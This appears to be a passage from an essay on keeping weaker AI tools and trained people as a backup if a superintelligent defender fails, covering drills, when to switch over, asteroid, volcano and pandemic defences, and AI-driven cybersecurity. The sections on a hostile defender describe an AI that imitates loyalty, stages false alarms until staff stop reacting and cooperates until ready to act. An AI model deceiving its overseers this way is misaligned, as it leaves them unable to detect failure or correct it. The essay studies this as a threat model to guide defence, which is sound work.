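On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected, and the two co-pilots had to fly by hand. The aircraft was sound, the speed readings soon returned, and holding the aircraft steady would have been enough. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the wings stalled. Less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's air accident investigators, the BEA, reported in 2012 that the co-pilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude, or in the procedure for unreliable speed readings there. They also found other causes, including the lack of a clear display showing that the speed readings disagreed.

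The Air France pilots were the backup for an automatic system that rarely failed, so they had few chances to practise what it did for them. A superintelligent defender would make this problem worse. After it had worked well for twenty years, there might be few working epidemiologists or grid engineers who had handled a real emergency without it. Written procedures would help only a little, since the pilots had a procedure and did not use it.

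People would therefore need regular drills in which they do the defender's job using only the tools. The most informative drills would shut the defender down, first in one town for an hour, then in larger regions for longer. A real shutdown exposes dependencies that an exercise on paper can't test because its planners don't know about them, such as a door lock or a payment system that nobody knew the defender was running.

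Drills also save time. In the earlier example of an outbreak that doubles every five days, starting five days sooner helped as much as doubling the number of cases the tools could contain. A practised team might gain those five days without better AI. But even after twenty successful drills in a row, the chance of failure could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level, and that assumes a real emergency resembles the drills.

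### When should people switch?

People may have to decide before they know whether the defender has failed. Let p be the probability that it has, B the loss they avoid by switching if it has failed, and C the loss they cause by switching if it has not. Switching is better on average when

pB > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(B + C)

With B = 90 and C = 10, the threshold is 10%, so people should sometimes switch even when they think the defender is probably working. At p = 20%, for instance, the average gain from switching is 0.2 × 90 − 0.8 × 10 = 10.

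B covers only the loss that the tools would prevent, which may be much less than the whole catastrophe. Weak tools therefore raise the threshold, and a quick, reversible switch lowers it:

| Invented case | B | C | Switch if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good tools, practised switch that people can quickly reverse | 90 | 2 | 2% |
| Good tools, ordinary switch | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Weak tools, ordinary switch | 15 | 10 | 40% |
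| Weak tools, very disruptive switch | 15 | 40 | 73% |

Delay can also raise the threshold for switching. If an outbreak grows while officials wait for better evidence, and B falls from 90 to 40, the threshold doubles from 10% to 20%. The officials could then have less reason to switch, even if they are more certain that the defender has failed.

After an outage, p is usually easy to estimate. It is harder to estimate after a missed threat, since the main evidence is likely to be a tool that contradicts the defender. In the earlier example, where the defender was wrong 1% of the time and the tools 20%, the defender was at fault in about 4% of disagreements, which is below the 10% threshold. If a second, independent tool also contradicts the defender, the chance that the defender is at fault rises to about 14%, and people should switch. If the second tool is a copy of the first, the chance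 stays at about 4%.

Even the 4% figure assumes that the tool is as accurate as usual on the problems the defender gets wrong. If the tool gets only 15% of those right, it contradicts the defender more often when the defender is right (20% of the time) than when the defender is wrong (15%). An alarm would then be slight evidence that the defender was right. The 1% figure would also be a guess, because people cannot count unnoticed threats. Jackson cites the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that when the parts of a complex system are tightly connected and there is little time to spare, people may struggle even to understand an error, let alone respond to it.

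In a hostile failure, the defender may control the evidence. If it behaves exactly as a loyal system would, its good behaviour is not evidence of loyalty, so staff who began with a 5% suspicion should still have it ten years later. The defender could also stage false alarms until staff stopped reacting. Real deception might be less perfect, and measurements that the defender cannot tamper with would help, but no one could estimate p reliably.

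The formula would give an absurd answer if B equaled the full harm of a hostile defender killing everyone, because almost any suspicion would justify switching and people could never use the defender at all. But B is much smaller than that if the tools would probably lose to a hostile defender, or if trying to switch would provoke it to attack. The threshold then depends mainly on how well the tools could resist, which is even harder to estimate than p.

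People can avoid some of this by deciding in advance. While they are calm, they could agree on triggers, such as two independent alarms about the same disease. They could also agree to take minor steps, such as starting up the tools, at a much lower p than a full switch requires. Another option is to hand over to the tools for a fixed week each year, whatever they believed about the defender. Protection would be weaker that week, but the handover would also serve as a drill. The defender's cooperation would be poor evidence of loyalty, because a hostile defender could cooperate every time until it was ready to act.

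## Could the tools handle asteroids, eruptions and pandemics?

Asteroids, volcanoes and natural diseases do not deliberately adapt to people's defences, so in an outage the tools would face much the same hazards as people face today. Much of the software needed already exists. People have to detect the threat, decide what to do and carry out a physical response. Better AI helps most with detection and planning, but the outcome often depends on telescopes, rockets, grain and vaccine factories, which intelligence cannot supply quickly.

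### How software finds and ranks asteroids

Survey telescopes photograph the same part of the sky several times, and software picks out the points of light that have moved. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile became fully operational in late June 2026. By September it had found at least 35,000 new asteroids, including 47 near-Earth ones (Andrews, 2026, *The Vera Rubin Observatory Might Accidentally Save the World*). Simulations predict that its ten-year survey will find 89,000 new near-Earth asteroids, 2.3 times as many as astronomers have found to date.

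Other programs then check whether a new asteroid could hit Earth. NASA's Sentry and the European Space Agency's Aegis work out which orbits fit the measured positions and follow those orbits forward in time. The share of them that reach Earth gives the probability of an impact. NASA's Center for Near-Earth Object Studies (CNEOS) shows how this number can change in an exercise about an imaginary asteroid, CNEOS's *The 2027 PDC Hypothetical Asteroid Impact Scenario*:

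| Date in the exercise | What happens | Chance of impact in July 2038 |
|---|---|---|
| Early July 2026 | Sentry and Aegis make their first estimates | 1 in 25,000 |
| 8 July | Nightly observations narrow the range of orbits | 0.1% |
| 12 July | Astronomers find the asteroid in older Rubin images | 16% |
| 31 July | The asteroid moves too close to the Sun to observe | 19% |

The asteroid stays on the same path throughout. The probability of impact rises as the range of possible orbits shrinks while still including Earth, and drops to zero if the range no longer includes Earth. This happened with the asteroid 2024 YR4, which triggered a high-level alert, according to Astronomy (2025). Its estimated chance of hitting Earth in 2032 peaked at about 3% in February 2025 and was almost zero a week later.

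The decision is easier than in an epidemic because there is more time. In the exercise, an international warning network issues a formal notice once the chance of impact passes 1%. Astronomers can observe the asteroid again in December 2026 and could be certain of an impact as early as February 2027. Waiting until then uses only a few months of the twelve years available.

Sentry, Aegis and a third system, NEODyS, all arrive at 19%. Their agreement is some protection against a programming error, but they rely on the same telescope observations, so a false or missing observation would affect all three.

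Missing observations are the bigger problem. NASA's planetary defence officer, Kelly Fast, said in February 2026 that the agency had located only about 40% of the roughly 25,000 near-Earth asteroids more than 140 metres across, which are large enough to destroy a city (The Washington Times, 2026). Astronomers have found nearly all of the much larger ones that could end civilisation, and none of those is on course to hit Earth. A more capable program could search old images better, but it could not find an asteroid that no telescope had recorded. NASA plans to launch an infrared telescope, NEO Surveyor, in September 2027 to look for dark asteroids that other surveys miss.

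A superintelligent defender might complete the asteroid catalogue before it failed. The orbits are predictable enough that an offline copy would stay useful for decades, so people should ask for one while the defender is working. After a hostile failure, they would need to check the copy against their own observations.

### Pushing an asteroid off course

In September 2022, NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid 151 metres across, at about 23,000 kilometres per hour. The impact shortened Dimorphos's orbit around a larger asteroid, Didymos, by 33 minutes. Timing this short orbit was easier than looking for a tiny change in a long orbit around the Sun, according to BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *A crater as big as a stadium has been spotted* (2026). Neither asteroid threatened Earth.

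The impact also threw out debris, which pushed the asteroid like the exhaust of a rocket. In the simplest case, where the debris flies straight back along the spacecraft's path,

MΔv = βmv

where M is the asteroid's mass, Δv its change in speed, m the spacecraft's mass and v its speed relative to the asteroid. The factor β would be 1 without debris. Song, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DART ejecta reveal the recoil momentum budget of a kinetic impact*, reconstructed the debris cloud from images and found β = 2.13 ± 0.19. The change in the pair's orbit around the Sun gave 2.0 ± 0.3 in *Direct detection of an asteroid's heliocentric deflection* (2026). The debris therefore roughly doubled the push.

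Engineers could not count on the same doubling with another asteroid. In Song and colleagues' representative model, debris moving faster than a metre per second made up only 4% of the ejected mass but supplied 71% of the extra push, so the result depends on how the particular asteroid breaks up on impact. In November 2026, the European spacecraft Hera sent back pictures showing Dimorphos tumbling, surrounded by hundreds of boulders, with a crater across its whole width. ESA's *Hera reveals stadium-sized asteroid crater from spacecraft impact* (2026) describes several of these findings as surprises and notes that the orbit changed much more than predicted.

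How hard people must push depends mostly on how early they do it. A push along the orbit makes the asteroid reach each point a little earlier or later on every lap. Over a time t, the shift grows to roughly 3 × Δv × t. To move an asteroid by one Earth radius, about 6,400 kilometres, people need approximately:

| Years between push and predicted impact | Change in speed needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67 mm per second |
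| 5 | 13 mm per second |
| 10 | 6.7 mm per second |
| 25 | 2.7 mm per second |

DART changed Dimorphos's speed by about 2.7 millimetres per second, so deflecting a threatening asteroid of that size would take a similar hit about 25 years in advance, a bigger spacecraft, or several spacecraft. The imaginary asteroid in the CNEOS exercise is 80 to 85 metres across. If it were as dense as Dimorphos, it would have about a sixth of the mass, and the same hit would change its speed by some 17 millimetres per second, so four years would be enough. CNEOS already offers an online program that does these calculations more exactly and works out possible launches.

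The physical response is therefore harder to provide than the planning. "We don't have [another] Dart just lying around," the planetary scientist Nancy Chabot told The Washington Times. A spacecraft and rocket kept ready for launch would probably strengthen the backup more than a smarter planning program would.

### Eruptions that nobody can stop

People cannot prevent an eruption, but they can evacuate and prepare for its effects. Rising magma often cracks rock, swells the ground and releases gas. Seismometers, satellite radar and gas sensors detect these signs, and software can find small earthquakes that human analysts would miss. Before Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in June 1991, scientists forecast a major eruption from such signs and officials moved tens of thousands of people away. The US Geological Survey estimates that this saved at least 5,000 lives.

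Warning signs at a volcano do not reliably show when it will erupt or how large the eruption will be. Earthquakes and swelling ground at Campi Flegrei, near Naples, led the authorities to move about 40,000 people out of the town of Pozzuoli in the early 1980s, but no eruption followed. In 2014, Japan's Mount Ontake erupted in a sudden burst of steam while its alert was at the lowest level, leaving 63 people dead or missing. Better software could reduce false alarms and missed eruptions only if the instruments record something that distinguishes a dangerous volcano from one that is only showing unrest.

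Sometimes a warning is good enough but officials fail to act on it. In October 1985, scientists in Colombia published a map showing that the town of Armero lay in the path of mudflows from the volcano Nevado del Ruiz. The volcano erupted in November, and the mud took more than two hours to reach Armero, but the authorities had not evacuated the town. About 23,000 people died there and in nearby areas. A more capable forecasting system would have made little difference unless it had also persuaded officials to act.

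Shelter planning matters even after a successful evacuation. Many of Pinatubo's victims died when roofs collapsed under wet ash, and measles later killed children in the evacuation camps. Strong roofs, clean water and measles vaccine would have saved some of them even with the same forecast.

A much larger eruption can send enough sulphur high into the atmosphere to dim sunlight and cool the world. After Tambora erupted in Indonesia in 1815, harvests failed the following year in parts of Europe and North America. Suppose the world's grain harvest fell by 20% for two years (an invented figure). Stocks usually hold about 30% of a year's consumption, so they would cover the shortage for a year and a half. Roughly a third of grain goes to animals, and giving people 60% of that would cover the shortage even without stocks.

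For deeper losses, *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* (2014), by David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce, proposed foods that need little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms grown on wood and protein from bacteria that live on natural gas. Present-day AI could help choose crops, route ships and plan rationing. It could not build food factories in a few weeks or stop governments from banning exports, so food supply and cooperation would limit how much it could help.

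### Finding a new virus in sewage

Common laboratory tests look for known genetic sequences, so they can miss a new virus. Sequencing reads a broad sample of all the genetic material present. A program can then look for viral sequences that are unfamiliar or that make up a growing share of the sample each week. Sewage is a convenient source because one sample covers a whole neighbourhood or city.

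The genetic signal of an outbreak in sewage is very faint. Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, combined sewage data with infection rates. They estimated that if 1% of a population caught Covid-19 in a week, the virus would account for between about one in 4 million and one in 2.6 billion of the sequences read. The range is wide because results differed greatly between the studies they analysed. A billion sequences would include about 240 from the virus in the best case and probably none in the worst.

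In a city of a million people, 1% is already 10,000 new infections a week. At 100 a week, even the best case would give only two or three viral reads per billion. Isolating respiratory viruses before sequencing cut the estimated cost of an early-warning system by a factor of 24 to 29 in two of the datasets, but this method selects sequences related to known viruses. For an unfamiliar virus, better sampling and more sequencing would help more than a smarter program.

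Detection also has to lead to action. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus on 10 January 2020, and the World Health Organization declared an international emergency 20 days later. Many governments waited until March to impose strong measures. In the earlier outbreak example, cases grew 16-fold in 20 days, so agreeing in advance on what triggers a response could help as much as a more sensitive detector.

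### Why faster vaccine design saves little time

Narrow AI tools and older general models can already help design treatments. In *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (2025), Swanson, Wu and colleagues had a team of AI agents, directed by human researchers, design small antibodies against newer variants of the Covid-19 virus. The agents ran on GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, and used specialised protein programs such as AlphaFold-Multimer. Of the 92 candidates they designed, two bound better to recent variants in laboratory tests while still binding strongly to the original virus. This setup is close to what a fallback layer might use, although an antibody that works in a test tube still needs much more development before it can become a medicine.

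Drug design has advanced further. Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *A generative deep learning approach to de novo antibiotic design*, used AI to propose new molecules and made 24 of them. Seven killed bacteria selectively, and two reduced drug-resistant infections in mice. Neither result shows that a drug would be safe and effective in people.

Vaccine design was fast even before these tools. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days after the virus's genome was published. The first volunteer received a dose in mid-March 2020, and American regulators authorised the vaccine that December. A superintelligence that produced the same design instantly would have saved a few days out of eleven months. It might have saved more by choosing a design easier to manufacture or by predicting side effects, but regulators would still have wanted evidence from human trials.

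With weaker tools, most of the delay in getting a vaccine is in trials and manufacturing. People could prepare by keeping factories running, agreeing on trial procedures and testing general vaccine designs in advance. Until a vaccine arrived, they would need to slow the disease in other ways.

### Could cleaner air stop measles?

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin estimates that cleaner air could cut transmission of airborne disease by a factor of 4, rapid notice of infection by 3, and modestly stronger immunity in the airways by 1.5. Together these would cut it by

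4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

times. Buterin gives the total more loosely as 10 to 20 times, and considers this enough to stop every existing airborne disease, even measles.

The basic reproduction number, R₀, is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak shrinks if countermeasures bring this number below 1. Textbooks usually put measles at 12 to 18. An 18-fold cut would reduce that to between 0.67 and 1, which would shrink an outbreak at the lower end and only just hold it steady at the upper end. A tenfold cut would leave it at 1.2 to 1.8, and measles would keep spreading. Buterin's claim about measles holds only near the top of his own range for the reduction, though most other airborne diseases are much easier to stop.

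The calculation also assumes that everybody adopts all three measures. Suppose instead that each reaches a share a of its target, meaning the share of transmission that would happen in treated air, the share of infected people who get rapid notice and stay away from others, and the share of exposed people with stronger immunity. If people mix evenly, the fraction of transmission left is

(1 − ¾a)(1 − ⅔a)(1 − ⅓a)

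The table applies this to measles with an R₀ of 15, and to a virus with an R₀ of 3, roughly that of the first strain of Covid-19:

| Adoption of each measure | Cut in transmission | Measles | Virus with R₀ of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18 times | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 11 times | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| 80% | 7.3 times | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 2.9 times | 5.2 | 1.04 |

Measles can still spread if the last 10% of people are missed. But if only half of people adopted the measures, that would almost stop the milder virus and would help against measles too. With an R₀ of 15, about 93% of people must be immune to stop an outbreak, but about 81% is enough if other measures lower the reproduction number to 5.2. Slower spread also gives people more time to start up the tools, as the outbreak example showed.

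Adoption would be patchy. If rich cities installed everything and poor ones nothing, the disease would spread at full speed in the poor ones, whatever the world average was. Buterin accepts that many of the measures look unrealistic on a short timeline. He answers that if the strongest AI can cover the world with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install lamps, filters and sensors in buildings. People cannot count on that speed after the defender fails, so they would need to install the equipment beforehand.

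### When the factors do not multiply

Multiplying the factors assumes that each measure removes the same proportion of whatever the others leave. Suppose someone with measles would infect 12 people, 9 in shared buildings and 3 at home. Clean air in the shared buildings prevents all 9 of those infections, leaving 3, a fourfold cut. Rapid notice keeps the person at home and prevents 8 of the same 9, leaving 4, a threefold cut. Multiplying the two cuts predicts that 1 infection would remain, but 3 remain because neither measure prevents infections at home. Stronger immunity would reduce the 3 to 2, and the outbreak would still grow.

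The same mathematics applies to two programs that fail on the same problems. The measures would do better than multiplication predicts if each worked where the other failed. For example, clean air might protect shared buildings while a separate place to stay protected the household. Intercept Fund's *Ending respiratory infections* also argues that no single technology is enough, and pairs air disinfection with a shot or pill that gives broad protection.

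An experiment described by Zimmer and Gutman (2026) gives some support to the figure of 4 for cleaner air. William and Mildred Wells installed ultraviolet lamps in Philadelphia schools. During a measles epidemic in 1940, about 13% of the children without immunity caught measles in classrooms with lamps, compared with 54% in classrooms without them. Later school trials found much weaker effects, probably because children also caught measles elsewhere, including on school buses.

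Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) tested ultraviolet units in the shared areas of four Australian care homes. The rate of respiratory infection was about 9% lower with the units on, a difference that could be due to chance. This is far smaller than a fourfold cut, but the units did not cover every place where residents could catch an infection. A fourfold cut is therefore better treated as a target for widespread, well-designed installation than as a measured effect of the lamps.

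### Defences that are already in the building

An installed lamp or filter needs very little intelligence to run. It removes viruses from the air without having to identify them, so it is useful whether the defender misses a threat or goes offline. It would protect people during the weeks when everyone still thought the new disease was seasonal flu.

Some newer designs give up part of this simplicity to save energy or target the response. The American health research agency ARPA-H is spending $150 million on what it calls "an immune system for every building", according to Zimmer and Gutman. In one planned system, samplers in schools switch on air filters when they detect a threat (Zimmer 2026). If the sensor or its software misses the virus, the filter stays off. As a fallback, these systems would be safer if staff could switch them on by hand, or if they ran all the time when the sensor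 failed.

Screening orders for synthetic DNA is another defence that people can set up in advance. Companies make DNA to order, and screening programs check these orders for sequences from dangerous organisms. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four such programs. Two reliably recognised dangerous sequences in pieces as short as 50 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, and the other two improved after an upgrade.

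On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy with the same 50-nucleotide threshold. Recipients of federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, who screen every order of that length or more with a program that the US standards agency NIST has verified, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must also refuse jobs that a verified program has not authorised. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It does not cover privately funded work, and NTI wants Congress to extend it to all suppliers.

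Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules on market access could lead suppliers in other countries to screen too. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set two targets for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*: more than 80% of companies screening both orders and customers, and 90% of providers correctly identifying dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

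Screening programs can run without a superintelligence, but they need an up-to-date list of what counts as dangerous. A separate team would have to keep its own list so that the backup did not share the defender's omissions.

### When somebody designs the disease

Someone who designs a disease can study published defences, such as the specification of an air filter, and prepare for them, which natural viruses cannot do even when they evolve quickly. If that person also has better AI than the fallback layer, past success against natural outbreaks is weak evidence of how well the tools would work. This affects every step, from the first warning to treatment.

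A new design is most likely to defeat screening, diagnostic tests and vaccines, because they have to recognise something about the organism. Filters, protective masks and keeping people apart block the route of infection instead, so they would still reduce the spread of an unfamiliar airborne disease. Buterin's 18-fold estimate depends heavily on measures that act on the air, which contribute a factor of 4. Without them, the other two measures give only 4.5, and one of those, rapid notice, depends on a test that can detect the infection.

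Buterin also says that his biological arguments do not cover mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things. Immune systems might fail to recognise them, and they could spread through soil and water as well as between people. Preventing the creation of such organisms matters far more than any response the tools could organise afterwards.

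The people running a fallback layer could publish their plans for natural disease and let other countries copy them. To guard against an attacker, it would make sense for them to keep some details private, such as which sewage sites they sample and what their newest tests look for, and to have independent teams search for weaknesses before an attacker does. These precautions would offer less protection against a hostile primary defender, which might have helped choose the sites and write the tests.

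## Could the tools defend computer systems against stronger AI attackers?

Computer security gives the best present evidence on how weaker AI does against a stronger opponent. A fallback layer built on open-weight models would start 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on cybersecurity tasks, and an attacker might have those closed models or something better. How much the lag matters depends on which part of the work the tools are doing. Closing a hole in a program takes five steps:

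1. Search a large body of code for the parts worth examining.
2. Spot what is wrong with a particular part.
3. Weed out false alarms.
4. Repair the flaw without breaking anything else.
5. Install the repaired version on every machine that runs the program.

The defender has to finish all five steps for every serious flaw, because an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw and a way to use it.

### Spotting a flaw that someone else has found

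In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. It gave selected companies access to the model through Project Glasswing so that they could repair critical software. AISLE, which sells its own AI system for finding and repairing flaws, then tested whether much weaker models could do the same analysis. Its founder describes the results in a blog post (Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*).

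Mythos Preview had found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a free operating system. AISLE gave eight cheap or open models just the function (a short section of a program) that contained the flaw, told them where the function's data came from, and asked them to assess it. All eight spotted the flaw. The smallest uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens.

The models differed sharply on a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in the related system OpenBSD. GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, identified the whole problem and proposed essentially the same fix OpenBSD had made. Qwen3 32B, which had rated the FreeBSD flaw correctly, labeled the OpenBSD code robust. No model was best at everything, which is a reason to keep several in a fallback layer.

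After AISLE published these results, a reader pointed out that one of the models also reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD code. AISLE then tested seven models on the repaired code, and they wrongly called it unsafe in 13 of 19 runs. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. This makes the score of eight out of eight much less impressive, because a program that called all code unsafe would have scored just as well.

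When an AI model searches a large program for rare flaws, even a low false-alarm rate can make most of its reports wrong. In a program with 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, a model that caught all ten but wrongly flagged 5% of the others would raise about 500 false alarms, so 98% of its reports would be wrong. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.1% for half the reports to be real. Fort accepts that such a model would overwhelm the people who maintain software, and argues that the system around the model must catch its errors.

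### Finding it without being shown

In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, which also sells code-scanning products, tested five models on a harder version of the task. Three were leading closed models, and two were ones Semgrep classes as open-source. Each model had eight attempts at each of the same two flaws and had to search the whole file instead of a single function.

In 80 attempts, the models never gave a complete and correct account of either flaw. They named the right function as the main problem and explained part of the cause in only three attempts. When Semgrep gave them just the function, they did much better. All three closed models recognised the nature of the FreeBSD flaw in every attempt, and Claude Opus 4.6 identified at least two of the three causes of the OpenBSD flaw every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro still missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight attempts.

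The two companies' results are compatible. AISLE showed that weak models can often confirm and explain a flaw once something else has narrowed the search. Its question about OpenBSD also hinted at the kind of error to look for. Semgrep showed that finding the flaw was much harder, even for some of the best models then on sale. Both tests covered only two flaws, and both companies had a commercial interest in the results.

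A fallback layer would benefit from having something other than the weaker model narrow the search. Semgrep got better results when a conventional program first picked out suspicious places and a model then examined them. The primary defender could also list risky code while it was still working, though a hostile defender could omit some of it.

Fort suggests making up for the models' weakness by running many cheap ones over everything. Twenty independent passes by a model with a 10% chance of noticing a flaw on each pass would find it 88% of the time, but repeated passes by one model are far from independent. Gemini's eight misses suggest that it would have missed the OpenBSD flaw on a ninth attempt too. In the whole-file test, Qwen at least mentioned the right OpenBSD function every time, while Opus never did, but Opus did much better than Qwen on FreeBSD. A mixture of models would therefore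 find more flaws than the same number of passes by one of them.

A good system built around a model can sometimes beat a stronger model. In May 2026, Mythos Preview scanned curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and found one minor flaw. After the maintainers had fixed it, AISLE's system found six more. However, AISLE's system can use any company's models, so this result is better evidence about good engineering than about weak AI. It also comes from only one program, which was unusually well checked.

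### How fast attackers can improve

AISI's tests show that AI attackers' abilities can change abruptly. AISI reported that, in April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then spent five months building a much harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

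AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models broke into the new network in every completed run, without human help. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. The times and costs come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*:

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
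|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models had several advantages that a real attacker might lack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. A typical run lasted more than 15 hours, which would have given an alert team many chances to notice something odd and disconnect machines. The result is strong evidence against relying on a well-configured network that nobody watches, but much weaker evidence about a network with active defenders.

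Other tests show a less abrupt improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the same two generations on attacks against real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

Zero Energy also shows that a network can withstand a fallback team's own tools and still be vulnerable to a stronger attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time it attacked the network, so a team testing with it might have called the network safe, but the next generation got in on every attempt it finished. The team could learn more by giving the weaker attacker an advantage, such as a stolen password or a map of the network, and seeing how far it got.

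Many attackers would not have the best AI, though. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC attributes the lower cost of these attacks largely to ready-made hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. During an outage of the superintelligent defender, the tools might therefore often face models no better than themselves, and ordinary precautions would still stop many attacks.

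### Why repair takes longer than discovery

Finding flaws helps only if somebody repairs them. The security company VulnCheck has been counting the results of Project Glasswing from Anthropic's public ledger. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports a total of 26,153 findings in September 2026, of which the ledger marked 202 as fixed. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) reports 37,966 findings and 217 fixes by early November. In about two months, Anthropic's models had added nearly 12,000 findings, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15.

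Much of the delay comes before repair starts. When Anthropic published *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), it had reviewed by hand only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws, and it described human checking as the bottleneck. Its new scanning service sends reports to projects that sign up, which moves some of that checking to the maintainers. VulnCheck found that curl's maintainers had rejected 19 of the 34 published reports on curl as not being security flaws.

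The ledger also leaves out many repairs. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German reply to VulnCheck, points out that the ledger covers only the open-source projects to which Anthropic itself reports flaws. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco also use Mythos on their own software, and the ledger doesn't include the flaws they quietly repair.

Well-staffed projects can repair flaws quickly. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand flaws in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The bottleneck therefore varies between projects, and it is probably tightest in small ones run by a few volunteers.

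When people install few repairs in time, speeding up repairs can help more than improving the tools. Suppose the tools find and confirm 80% of the serious flaws, but people write and install repairs for only 10% of those in time. Then 8% of the serious flaws are fixed in time. Tools that found and confirmed every serious flaw would raise that to only 10%. With the same tools, installing repairs for half of the confirmed flaws in time would raise it to 40%.

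KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that after the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and install software fixes within hours. That is difficult for a hospital or a power station, where a faulty update could do as much harm as an attack. David Chismon of the NCSC argues in Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An organisation that lets an AI agent rewrite its own systems suffers the damage from its mistakes, while an attacker loses little if an agent crashes someone else's machine.

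A superintelligent defender might do all this work itself. If it failed, the fallback layer would have to finish its repairs, and publishing them all at once would show attackers where to look. It would be wise to keep the backlog short while the defender was working, and to make sure human teams could test and install repairs without the defender's help.

### Software that people have already proved safe

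Repairs would matter less if the software had fewer flaws to begin with. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that many programs reuse. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that such proofs used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most software.

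The work started from existing tests that feed a library large numbers of odd inputs to see whether any cause a crash. These tests can't cover every input, since there are 2⁸⁰⁰ possible inputs of 100 bytes alone. Claude turned the tests into mathematical statements about every input up to a set size, then proved them. The proofs contain about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). That is too much for a person to read, but a proof checker can check it all. While working on the proofs, Claude also found hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed, and prepared fixes for them.

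These proofs would suit a fallback layer because they keep protecting people after the AI that wrote them has failed. They also apply to the compiled program, not just the source code. If a corrupt compiler like Thompson's inserted something that could crash the program, the proof would fail. But the proof would not rule out a secret password that let an intruder in without causing a crash, because that would not violate the property being proved.

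The guarantee is also limited to 239 entry points, the places where the tests feed data into a library, and to inputs under 64 megabytes, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains. It assumes a mathematical model of Linux and of a type of processor called RISC-V. Most laptops and servers use other processors, which need a different compiled program with its own proof.

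Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that AI could make such proofs cheap enough that security would no longer depend on a race to repair flaws. Galois works in verification, so it has an interest in this view. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* is more cautious. It considers widely used programs of under 200,000 lines the safer choices and recommends other protections for larger ones. For a fallback layer, that would mean starting with the programs that check updates, control pumps and separate one part of a network from another.

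### Leaving attackers less to reach

People can also disconnect systems, or remove features that nobody needs. Suppose there are 100 flaws that an attacker could reach from the internet. The tools find and repair 90% of them in time, and the attacker independently finds half. Each flaw then has a 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% chance of giving the attacker a way in. The chance that none of them does is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The table shows what happens if people improve the tools or reduce the number of reachable flaws:

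| Reachable flaws | Share the tools miss | Share the attacker finds | Chance of no way in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 50% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 5% | 50% | 8% |
| 10 | 10% | 50% | 60% |
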